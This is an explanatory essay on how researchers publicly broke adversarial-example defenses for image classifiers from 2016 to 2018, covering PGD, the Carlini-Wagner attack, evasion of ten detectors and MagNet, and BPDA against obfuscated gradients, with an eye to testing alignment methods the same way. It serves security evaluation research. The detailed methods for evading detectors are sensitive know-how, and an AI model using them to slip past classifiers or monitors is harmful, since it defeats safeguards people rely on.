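# The public breaking of adversarial-example defenses, and whether alignment methods can be tested the same way

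## Adversarial examples, threat models and what counts as a break

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a truck correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel colors by amounts a person would barely notice, and the classifier then outputs "dog". A defense is a model, training method or added component that its designers claim will resist such inputs. Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of researchers attacked defenses that leading machine-learning conferences had accepted and showed publicly that most of them did not work.

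Publicly breaking adversarial-example defenses resembles cryptanalysis, in which people test ciphers by trying to break them and publish the attacks that succeed. Little else in machine learning is tested this way. The practice interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because alignment methods also come with claims that are hard for their designers to check. Whether anyone could test those methods the same way depends on conventions about what a defense is claimed to do and what its attacker may do.

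Attacks of this sort predate the term "adversarial example". *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, begins with attempts to evade linear spam filters. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term while helping to write a 2013 paper led by Christian Szegedy, and notes that Battista Biggio's group had published gradient-based attacks earlier that year. Goodfellow now prefers a broader definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. It would include a photo he took of an apple in a mesh bag to try to confuse a vision model. Most defense papers claimed robustness only to small changes.

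### The classifier and its gradient

CIFAR-10, a standard test bed for this work, is a set of small color images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier computes ten scores, one per class, from these numbers, x, using a large set of adjustable weights, θ. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

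Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the model's answer is, where y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. It is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct class 90 percent and about 4.6 if it gives it 1 percent. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training software computes the gradient, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new images until the loss is low.

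Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, but the same software can also hold the weights fixed and compute the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers. An attacker then uses those slopes to change the image so that the loss rises.

### Distances and budgets

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal definition. For a classifier f and an image x with true label y, an adversarial example is an image x′ such that the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack must make f(x′) = t for a particular wrong class t. Papers that propose attacks tend to use targeted ones because they are harder to carry out, and papers that propose defenses tend to test against untargeted ones because they are harder to defend against.

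A perturbation counts as small if its distance from the original input is within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget, ε. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input number. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, sets ε at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the L∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3 percent of the range.

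The L2 budget lets an attacker shift one number by half its range, or every number by a little over two levels. Shifting every number by eight levels, the most the L∞ budget allows, produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the L2 budget. The single large shift is far outside the L∞ budget. Resistance to attacks under one distance therefore does not guarantee resistance under the other.

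Goodfellow justifies the budget as a way to label altered images, whereas people often assume that it exists to keep the change invisible. An evaluator who scores a model on thousands of altered images needs the right answer for each, and asking people is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn a truck into a dog, the altered image keeps the original's label. He favors L∞ for images for the same reason, because a separate limit on every pixel stops the attacker from erasing a pen stroke or drawing a new one. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, he found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart in L2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 put it 4.8 away from its original, though it was still a 4.

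He still calls the setup a toy game, and others doubt the particular numbers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that standard attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch almost all the altered images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such threat models are "highly limited" but defend them because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. These complaints are about how much robustness at 8/255 matters in practice. An attacker can settle whether a defense has the robustness it claims without deciding how much that robustness matters.

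### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of both attack and defense. The attacker picks a random starting point x₀ within the budget around the original image and then, for the L∞ distance, repeats one line:

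xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function discards the sizes of the slopes and keeps only their directions, +1 or −1. This suits L∞, which limits each value separately, so changing a value with a weak slope doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The step size α sets how far each value moves in a round. Proj, the projection, clips any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. After a set number of rounds, the attacker checks whether the classifier's answer has changed. The method is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Under L2, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer.

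An earlier and cheaper attack takes one jump of size ε and stops. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method. The gap between the two attacks is easy to see on the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues built by adversarial training, that is, by training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learned. In their notation the training solves

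min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ ranges over the changes within the budget and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The model classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Under the one-step attack at eight levels it managed 56.1 percent, under PGD with seven steps of two levels each 50.0 percent, and under twenty such steps 45.8 percent. The model and the budget stayed the same throughout; only the attacker's effort changed.

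Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would push the figure much lower. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. The conjecture assumes that the gradient is useful for finding adversarial examples. In some defenses it is not, so later attackers needed substitutes such as BPDA, which approximates a missing gradient, and EOT, which averages over a random one.

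### Why many small changes add up

It may seem odd that a shift of 3 percent per number can do so much. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of its 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "truck" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants a lower score subtracts 8/255 from every input with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to every input with a negative one. All 3,072 changes push the score the same way, and it falls by

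3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

With random signs most of the pushes cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Both perturbations have the same size in L∞ and in L2, but the worst-case one moves the score 55 times as far. It takes a truck's score from 0.5 to −0.46. With random signs, pushing that score below zero would take a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations. The attacker can find the worst case exactly with a single gradient-sign step, because the gradient of a linear score is the list of weights.

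Real networks showed the same contrast between random noise and attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with added random noise as large as the changes the attacker was allowed to make. The fast gradient sign method fooled it on 86.2 percent of images, only slightly less than the 89.4 percent for an unprotected network. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9 percent.

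It is less clear whether deep networks are vulnerable *because* they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version, more densely packed than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The arithmetic is still a reason not to rely on random testing. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has less than a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a million trials. Random testing can therefore miss a failure that an attacker could find by following the gradient.

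### What the attacker knows

A defense's claim holds only under a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and defense code. Black-box attackers have less. Some can query the model and see its output probabilities, some see only the final label, and some cannot query it at all. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for all of these. An attacker without the weights can still succeed, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Seven-step PGD run on an independently trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model cut the original model's accuracy to 64.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent when the attack was run on the original itself.

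Researchers usually assume the white-box setting, following a principle from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in the *Journal des sciences militaires* in January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. He meant secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines, not of the key. He reasoned that an army hands its equipment to so many people that any engagement might expose it, whereas correspondents can change a key at will, which was his third requirement. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security must rest on the choice of keys alone, along with Claude Shannon's shorter one, "the enemy knows the system."

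Kerckhoffs also argued for publishing attacks. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that he blamed the poor ciphers of his day on ignorance of how earlier ones had failed, and thought officers would keep blundering until they learned to decrypt.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defense may keep a secret if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. By this standard, a defense may keep secret the fresh random numbers it draws for each input, but not a fixed random vector it adds to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

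Full access achieves little if the attacker does not use it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defense works. Goodfellow observes that when the attacker has to move first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Software learned to read text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words meant to defeat it, in this way. When the defender moves first, defending becomes extremely difficult. *Wild Patterns* describes a case that predates most of this literature. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files, attacked it themselves, and supposed that nonlinear detectors could resist evasion. But that attack did not target the system, and when they later used a gradient-based attack on such detectors, they found that the detectors could be evaded.

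### Robust accuracy and breaks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each one within the budget. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* presents the difference from ordinary testing as a change to one line of code. Instead of evaluating the model on `x_test`, the test images, the program evaluates it on `A(x_test, model)`, the output of an attack that takes both the images and the model as input.

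An image counts toward robust accuracy only if no perturbation within the budget fools the model, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Published figures are therefore upper bounds unless they come with a proof, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images. A certified defense does come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, which gives a lower bound, often a very low one. Evaluators can tighten the upper bound by combining attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool a model on half the images, the combined figure is 50 percent when they succeed on the same half and zero when they succeed on opposite halves.

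A weak attack can even produce impossible accuracy scores. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70 percent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray square, leaving a classifier no way to tell which images originally showed trucks and which showed dogs.

An attack breaks a defense if it shows that the designers' claim fails under the threat model they stated. If the designers claim resistance to changes of L2 length up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues write, an attack must keep its changes below that length. Success with small L∞ changes would be worth publishing, but it would not be a break, because the designers made no claim about such changes. A break also need not reduce accuracy to zero. If designers claim 60 percent accuracy under attack and an attack within the stated limit reduces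 it to 30 percent, the claim is false even though some robustness remains. Tramèr and colleagues similarly caution that their own attacks refute particular evaluations but don't show that the ideas behind the defenses have no merit.

A defender makes a claim about every perturbation within the budget, and an attacker can refute it by finding some that work. One image can be enough against a certified defense, while refuting a claimed percentage takes one attack that succeeds on enough images to push the figure below the claim. Anyone who has the model can check the result by measuring the distances, running the classifier and counting, however the attacker found the images. A failed attack doesn't establish that the defense is sound, and a hundred more failures with the same method would hardly help. The attack may have failed because of a bug, too few steps or a badly chosen loss, and Carlini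 and colleagues say that correctable errors of this kind are very often the cause. They call robustness "a negative goal" because the designer has to show that no attack works, but can only show that certain attacks did not.

In a memo to amateur cipher designers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer," "can create an algorithm that ..." Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, though Schneier, in *Schneier's Law*, traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier objects that people offer their failure to break their own cipher as proof that it is secure. The only proof he would accept is years of analysis by the best cryptographers.

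Most papers proposing defenses in machine learning did not yet include even a serious attempt by the designers to break their own defense. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses evaluated against adaptive attacks was still close to zero in 2017.

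## 2016–2017: defensive distillation and ten detection methods fall

### Defensive distillation

In early 2016 one of the few defenses that appeared to work was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a technique for compressing a large network into a smaller one. It changes how a classifier uses its softmax, the final step that turns the ten class scores, or logits, into probabilities:

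F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

Z(x)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is a "temperature" that is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60 percent for 7 and 40 percent for 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using those probabilities instead of the labels, and sets T back to 1 before using it. The designers expected the softer labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too closely, so that small changes to those images would change its answers less.

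Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. The average size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as a sign of a smoother model. They wrote that distillation "does not start an arms race", and that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

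In July 2016, two researchers at Berkeley adapted an attack to defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the tiny gradients to the change of temperature. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

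Suppose that in an ordinary network the logit for "truck" leads the logit for "dog" by 10. The probability of "dog" is then about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, which is small but still has a usable slope. Distillation multiplies every logit by 100, so the lead becomes 1,000 and the probability falls to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. The program's 32-bit numbers cannot hold anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both the probability and its slope as zero. An attacker following the gradient therefore gets no direction. But the multiplication doesn't change which logit is largest, so an image that fooled the network before still fools it afterwards.

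The repair was to divide the logits by T again in the attacker's calculation. With that and two smaller changes, the designers' attack reached its target class on 96.4 percent of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The designers' limit was 112 pixels, so the attack broke the defense under their own threat model.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), dated July 19, reported a second success for the defense. Distillation cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST from 88 percent to under 1.5 percent. But that method was another existing attack, run without modification, and it also depended on the gradient.

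### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The following month the Berkeley pair published a more general attack, which became the main tool for the breaks of 2017. PGD fixes a budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier output a chosen target class t:

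minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. In the second, f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If "truck" has a logit of 12 and the target "dog" has 9, f is 3, and it reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant c sets how heavily the search weights f relative to the size of the change. The attacker finds a good c by binary search, running up to 10,000 optimization steps for each value tried. The average size of the successful changes, which these papers call the distortion, is the score for a defense. A strong defense should force the attacker to make larger changes.

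The confidence parameter κ sets how far the search pushes the target class, "dog", ahead of its rivals. At κ = 0, the search gains nothing more once "dog" draws level, while at κ = 5 it continues until "dog" leads by 5. A larger κ requires somewhat more distortion, but the resulting image is more likely to fool other models as well.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on an ordinary MNIST network. With randomly chosen targets, the logit version above always succeeded, while three versions built on raw probabilities succeeded only 44 to 55 percent of the time, because no single c suited the whole search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. In one probability-based loss, the slope was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the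 adversarial one, roughly half a million times steeper. If c is large enough to start the search, the size of the change has almost no influence later on, and if c suits the end of the search, the search never starts. The slope of the logits varies much less, so a single c can work throughout. Probability-based attacks already had this weakness on ordinary networks, and distillation only worsened it until they failed completely.

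The new attack has three versions, each using a different distance measure, and all three succeeded on every image against both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average change needed to make a network misclassify an image as a randomly chosen class. L0 is the number of pixels changed.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
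|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is a little harsh on the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80 percent. But the resulting L∞ distance of 0.023 is still less than six of the 255 brightness levels. The designers had made their claim about the number of input values an attacker must alter, and that number rose by less than a fifth.

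Raising the distillation temperature from T = 1 to T = 100 had cut the success rate of the designers' attack on MNIST from 91 percent to about 0.5 percent. With the new L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Raising the temperature had only made the older attack fail more often.

An attacker could also fool the distilled network without using its gradients, by building adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them. With κ at 40, nearly all of them worked. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed only κ = 20, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

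Papernot and McDaniel, who helped design the defense, accepted the result. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that the original method "can now be evaded" and blamed gradient masking, in which a defense destroys the gradients that attacks use but leaves the model's errors uncorrected. They proposed a revised version and checked it for masking by comparing direct attacks with attacks transferred from other models.

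### Ten detectors

By then many researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them, which seemed easier. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a May 1 report from a leading machine-learning conference, Krakovna (2017) described two such detectors and judged that defense was "starting to catch up". Later that month the Berkeley pair released a study in which they defeated both detectors and eight others.

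Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection schemes from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both it and the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither the detector nor its exact training data, so the attacker trains a substitute and hopes that examples that fool it will also fool the original.

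Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers had believed. Against tailored attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. In the table, arrows show how the mean L2 distortion changed when the attacker also had to evade the defense. Several methods use principal components, which are the directions along which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least.

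| Scheme | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | The classifier has an added "adversarial" class | MNIST 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong | A second network inspects the image | MNIST 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen | A second network inspects the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Looks for unusual activity in the last principal components | Evadable on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 |
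| Bhagoji | Gives the classifier only the first principal components | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Li, inner layers | Tests the principal components of inner layers | Rejects 92% of natural MNIST images, 98% on CIFAR-10 |
| Grosse, batch test | Compares a whole batch with natural images | Misses batches of 100, and of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 |
| Feinman, density | Checks whether inner-layer values resemble those of training images | MNIST 2.05 → 3.81, useless on CIFAR-10 |
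| Feinman, dropout | Switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answers agree | MNIST 2.05 → 3.68, CIFAR-10 up fivefold to 1.1 |
| Li, blur | Blurs the image before classifying it | No increase |

The gap between attacks that ignore a defense and attacks that target it is clearest in two detectors, one by Kathrin Grosse's group and one by Zhitao Gong's. Grosse's group generated adversarial examples from the training images, labeled them all as an eleventh class, "adversarial", and retrained the classifier on both sets. Gong's group left the classifier alone and trained a separate network to tell natural images from altered ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both detectors for MNIST and trained them on examples from their own strong attack, which gave the detectors better training data than the weaker attacks in common use would have. When the attacker ignored the detector,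 Grosse's detector caught 98.5 percent of new adversarial examples and Gong's caught 98 percent.

Then they attacked the defended systems directly and succeeded every time against both schemes. The attack needed 10 percent more mean distortion for Grosse's scheme and 13 percent more for Gong's. Withholding the detector from the attacker hardly helped either. When the attacker had to train a substitute for Grosse's network on a separate half of the data, 98 percent of the examples still transferred, at a distortion of 5.3 compared with 5.1 for undefended networks.

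### One function to attack

Grosse's detector was already part of the classifier, so the attack needed no change. Gong's was a separate network, and an attacker who fooled the classifier might still set off the alarm. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single function with N + 1 classes, where N is the number of real ones:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ, the score of the alarm class N + 1

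Here Z_F gives the classifier's logits, and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest class logit is 12, a detector output of 0.5 gives the alarm class a score of 1.5 × 12 = 18, so it wins. An output of −0.5 gives it a score of 6, so it loses. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on G with "dog" as the target. The loss f requires "dog" to outscore every other class, including the alarm class, so any solution fools both networks. The pair chose this formula because it is mostly linear, which lets one value of c work for the whole search.

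The same method failed at first against the dropout detector, which still caught 60 percent of the examples. An attacker who stopped there might have reported a partly successful defense. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which was computed from probabilities and so brought back the problem with c. They dropped the merged function, sampled several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and added up the attack losses across all of them. If every copy labels an image "dog", the detector measures little disagreement. The new attack worked 98 percent of the time.

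The dropout detector was nonetheless the best of the ten. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one they had not completely broken, because it made a direct attack about as hard as one that has to transfer to an unknown model. The changes to MNIST images were becoming almost large enough for a person to notice, but those to CIFAR-10 images remained imperceptible even after the fivefold increase.

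### MagNet and combined defenses

In *MagNet*, Meng (2017) conceded that an attacker with full access would win and claimed security only against attackers with less access. MagNet uses auto-encoders, networks trained on natural images to reproduce their input. It rejects images that its auto-encoders reproduce badly and passes the rest through an auto-encoder before classification to try to remove any small adversarial changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the auto-encoder doing the cleaning. Meng therefore proposed training many auto-encoders and picking one at random for each run, much as the users of a cipher pick a key, and reported 80 percent accuracy against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the auto-encoders' parameters.

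Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted that restriction. They trained 32 auto-encoders of their own and searched for images that got past all of them, using a stricter alarm threshold than the real defender's to leave some margin. The images fooled the defender's separately trained system 99 percent of the time on MNIST and 100 percent on CIFAR-10. Mean distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The comparison with keys fails because the wrong key to a good cipher reveals nothing about the message, whereas auto-encoders trained for the same job are similar enough that fooling 32 of them usually means fooling the next one.

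Combining several weak defenses did not produce a strong one either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations and succeeded on every image they tried against the first two. One combination, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if they differ. Its designers had reported 99.74 percent detection accuracy on MNIST against attacks not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the full combination needed a mean distortion of 0.60, less than the 0.95 needed against color reduction alone. Adding a component in this way cannot make a system easier to fool, so the 0.95 figure probably reflects a weaker search. On MNIST the combination needed 4.76. The paper describes this as very small, but it is larger than the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow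 had found between a 4 and a 9.

The second combination was a committee of classifiers, most of them specializing in classes that attacks often confuse. It raised the distortion on MNIST by 81 percent, to 2.50. For the third, He and colleagues combined Gong's and Metzen's detectors with Feinman's density detector on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors shared some weaknesses. Examples made to fool Gong's detector alone also got past Feinman's 96 percent of the time and Metzen's 43 percent of the time. Examples made for Feinman's fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time, but a search aimed at all three at once could still find images that none of them flagged.

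### The habits of known attacks

Many of these detectors did detect a real difference between adversarial and natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples put far more weight than natural images on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the last components consist mostly of them. The usual attacks changed every pixel, including those at the border, but an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, the difference disappeared.

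Other detectors had learned to recognize only particular attacks. Metzen's detector caught 99 percent of examples from two older, simpler attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version the pair could train caught 81 percent and also rejected 28 percent of natural images, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. Feinman's density detector was based on the assumption that adversarial examples would produce activations in the network's inner layers unlike those of training data. On CIFAR-10, 80 percent of them produced more typical activations than the images they were made from.

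The designers could have found much of this themselves. Carlini and Wagner advised them to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the detector still fails, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST and release their code. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined had done none of it. Designers of seven of the ten schemes had not released code, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those defenses from their descriptions. One could argue that a rebuilt detector was weaker than the original, particularly Metzen's, which they found very hard to train. Meng was unusual in 2017 for trying an adaptive attack at all and reporting that the attack succeeded.

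## 2018: obfuscated gradients and the defenses accepted at ICLR

In late January 2018, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, announced which papers it would present that spring. Eleven of them proposed ways to resist or detect adversarial examples, according to a WIRED article that Zeus News reprinted. Three days after the announcement, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, claimed on a webpage to have broken seven of the eleven. His preprint with Carlini and Wagner is dated February 1, which would put the announcement on January 29.

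Three days is too short to rebuild and attack seven defenses, but the attackers could begin well before the decisions because ICLR posts submissions on a public website, OpenReview, during review.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the accepted defenses whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two certified defenses and one presented as secure only in the black-box setting. Their February preprint covered eight defenses, and they found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The published version gives the count as "7 of 9" because they added a defense by Taesik Na's group, which did not rely on obfuscated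 gradients.

The designers had tested their defenses. In a talk at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the study won a best paper award, Athalye and colleagues noted that most of the defense papers spent about half their length on evaluation. By then, testing a defense with an iterative attack such as PGD was standard practice. Those attacks had failed because the gradients they followed did not lead to adversarial examples, which was much the same reason that earlier attacks had failed on defensive distillation.

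### Three ways to lose a gradient

Carlini and Wagner had repaired distillation's gradient by dividing the logits by the temperature, but this helped only against distillation. They and Athalye now looked for repairs that would work on whole families of defenses.

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass works out the model's output layer by layer. The backward pass returns through the same layers in reverse and multiplies their slopes together. Suppose a defense g alters an image before it reaches a classifier f. For a single input number, the slope of the whole system is

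g′(x) · f′(g(x))

If g′(x) is zero or wrong, the product is useless, however informative the classifier's own slope may be.

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three ways this happens. *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense contains a step whose output jumps, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. *Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that draw random numbers each time they run, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defenses that run a long computation on the image before classifying it, so the backward pass multiplies hundreds of slopes. If each of 200 steps has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is about 190 million.

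Gradient masking, the older term, also covers networks that learn misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues reserved "obfuscated" for defenses whose design guarantees misleading gradients. They thought some designers had broken the gradient by accident while pursuing another idea, although the word "obfuscated" suggests intent.

### Rounding, and a stand-in for the backward pass

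A defense might round each color value to the nearest tenth to try to wipe out small changes. Values of 0.66 and 0.67 would both become 0.7. The rounding function's slope is zero between jumps and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Over a longer range, though, the output rises about as fast as the input, with an average slope of about 1. For example, raising a value from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the rounded value by 0.5.

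Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, uses the diagonal's slope in place of the staircase's. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker pretends that the defense left the image alone:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In practice, the attacker runs the current image x̂ through the real defense, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the unprocessed image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on the defense.

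The shortcut works for any defense whose output resembles its input. For other defenses, the attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the layer without useful gradients and substitutes it on the backward pass only. Using the smooth function on both passes is simpler, but it means attacking a different model. That version failed completely against one of the nine defenses and was many times less effective against another.

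### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behavior of networks. He was also one of the four designers of thermometer encoding, which was an attempt to break up that linearity. The encoding replaces each color value x with a row of l digits:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a color value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not those from 0.7 to 1.0, so it becomes 1111110000. Brighter colors produce more ones, like mercury rising in a thermometer.

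The encoding has the same problem as rounding. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves all ten digits the same, so the gradient is zero. Adversarial changes still exist, because an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can lower a value of 0.62 to 0.589, which turns the sixth digit from 1 to 0, but the attacker can't use the gradient to find which values to lower.

Athalye and colleagues restored the gradient with this stand-in:

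τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

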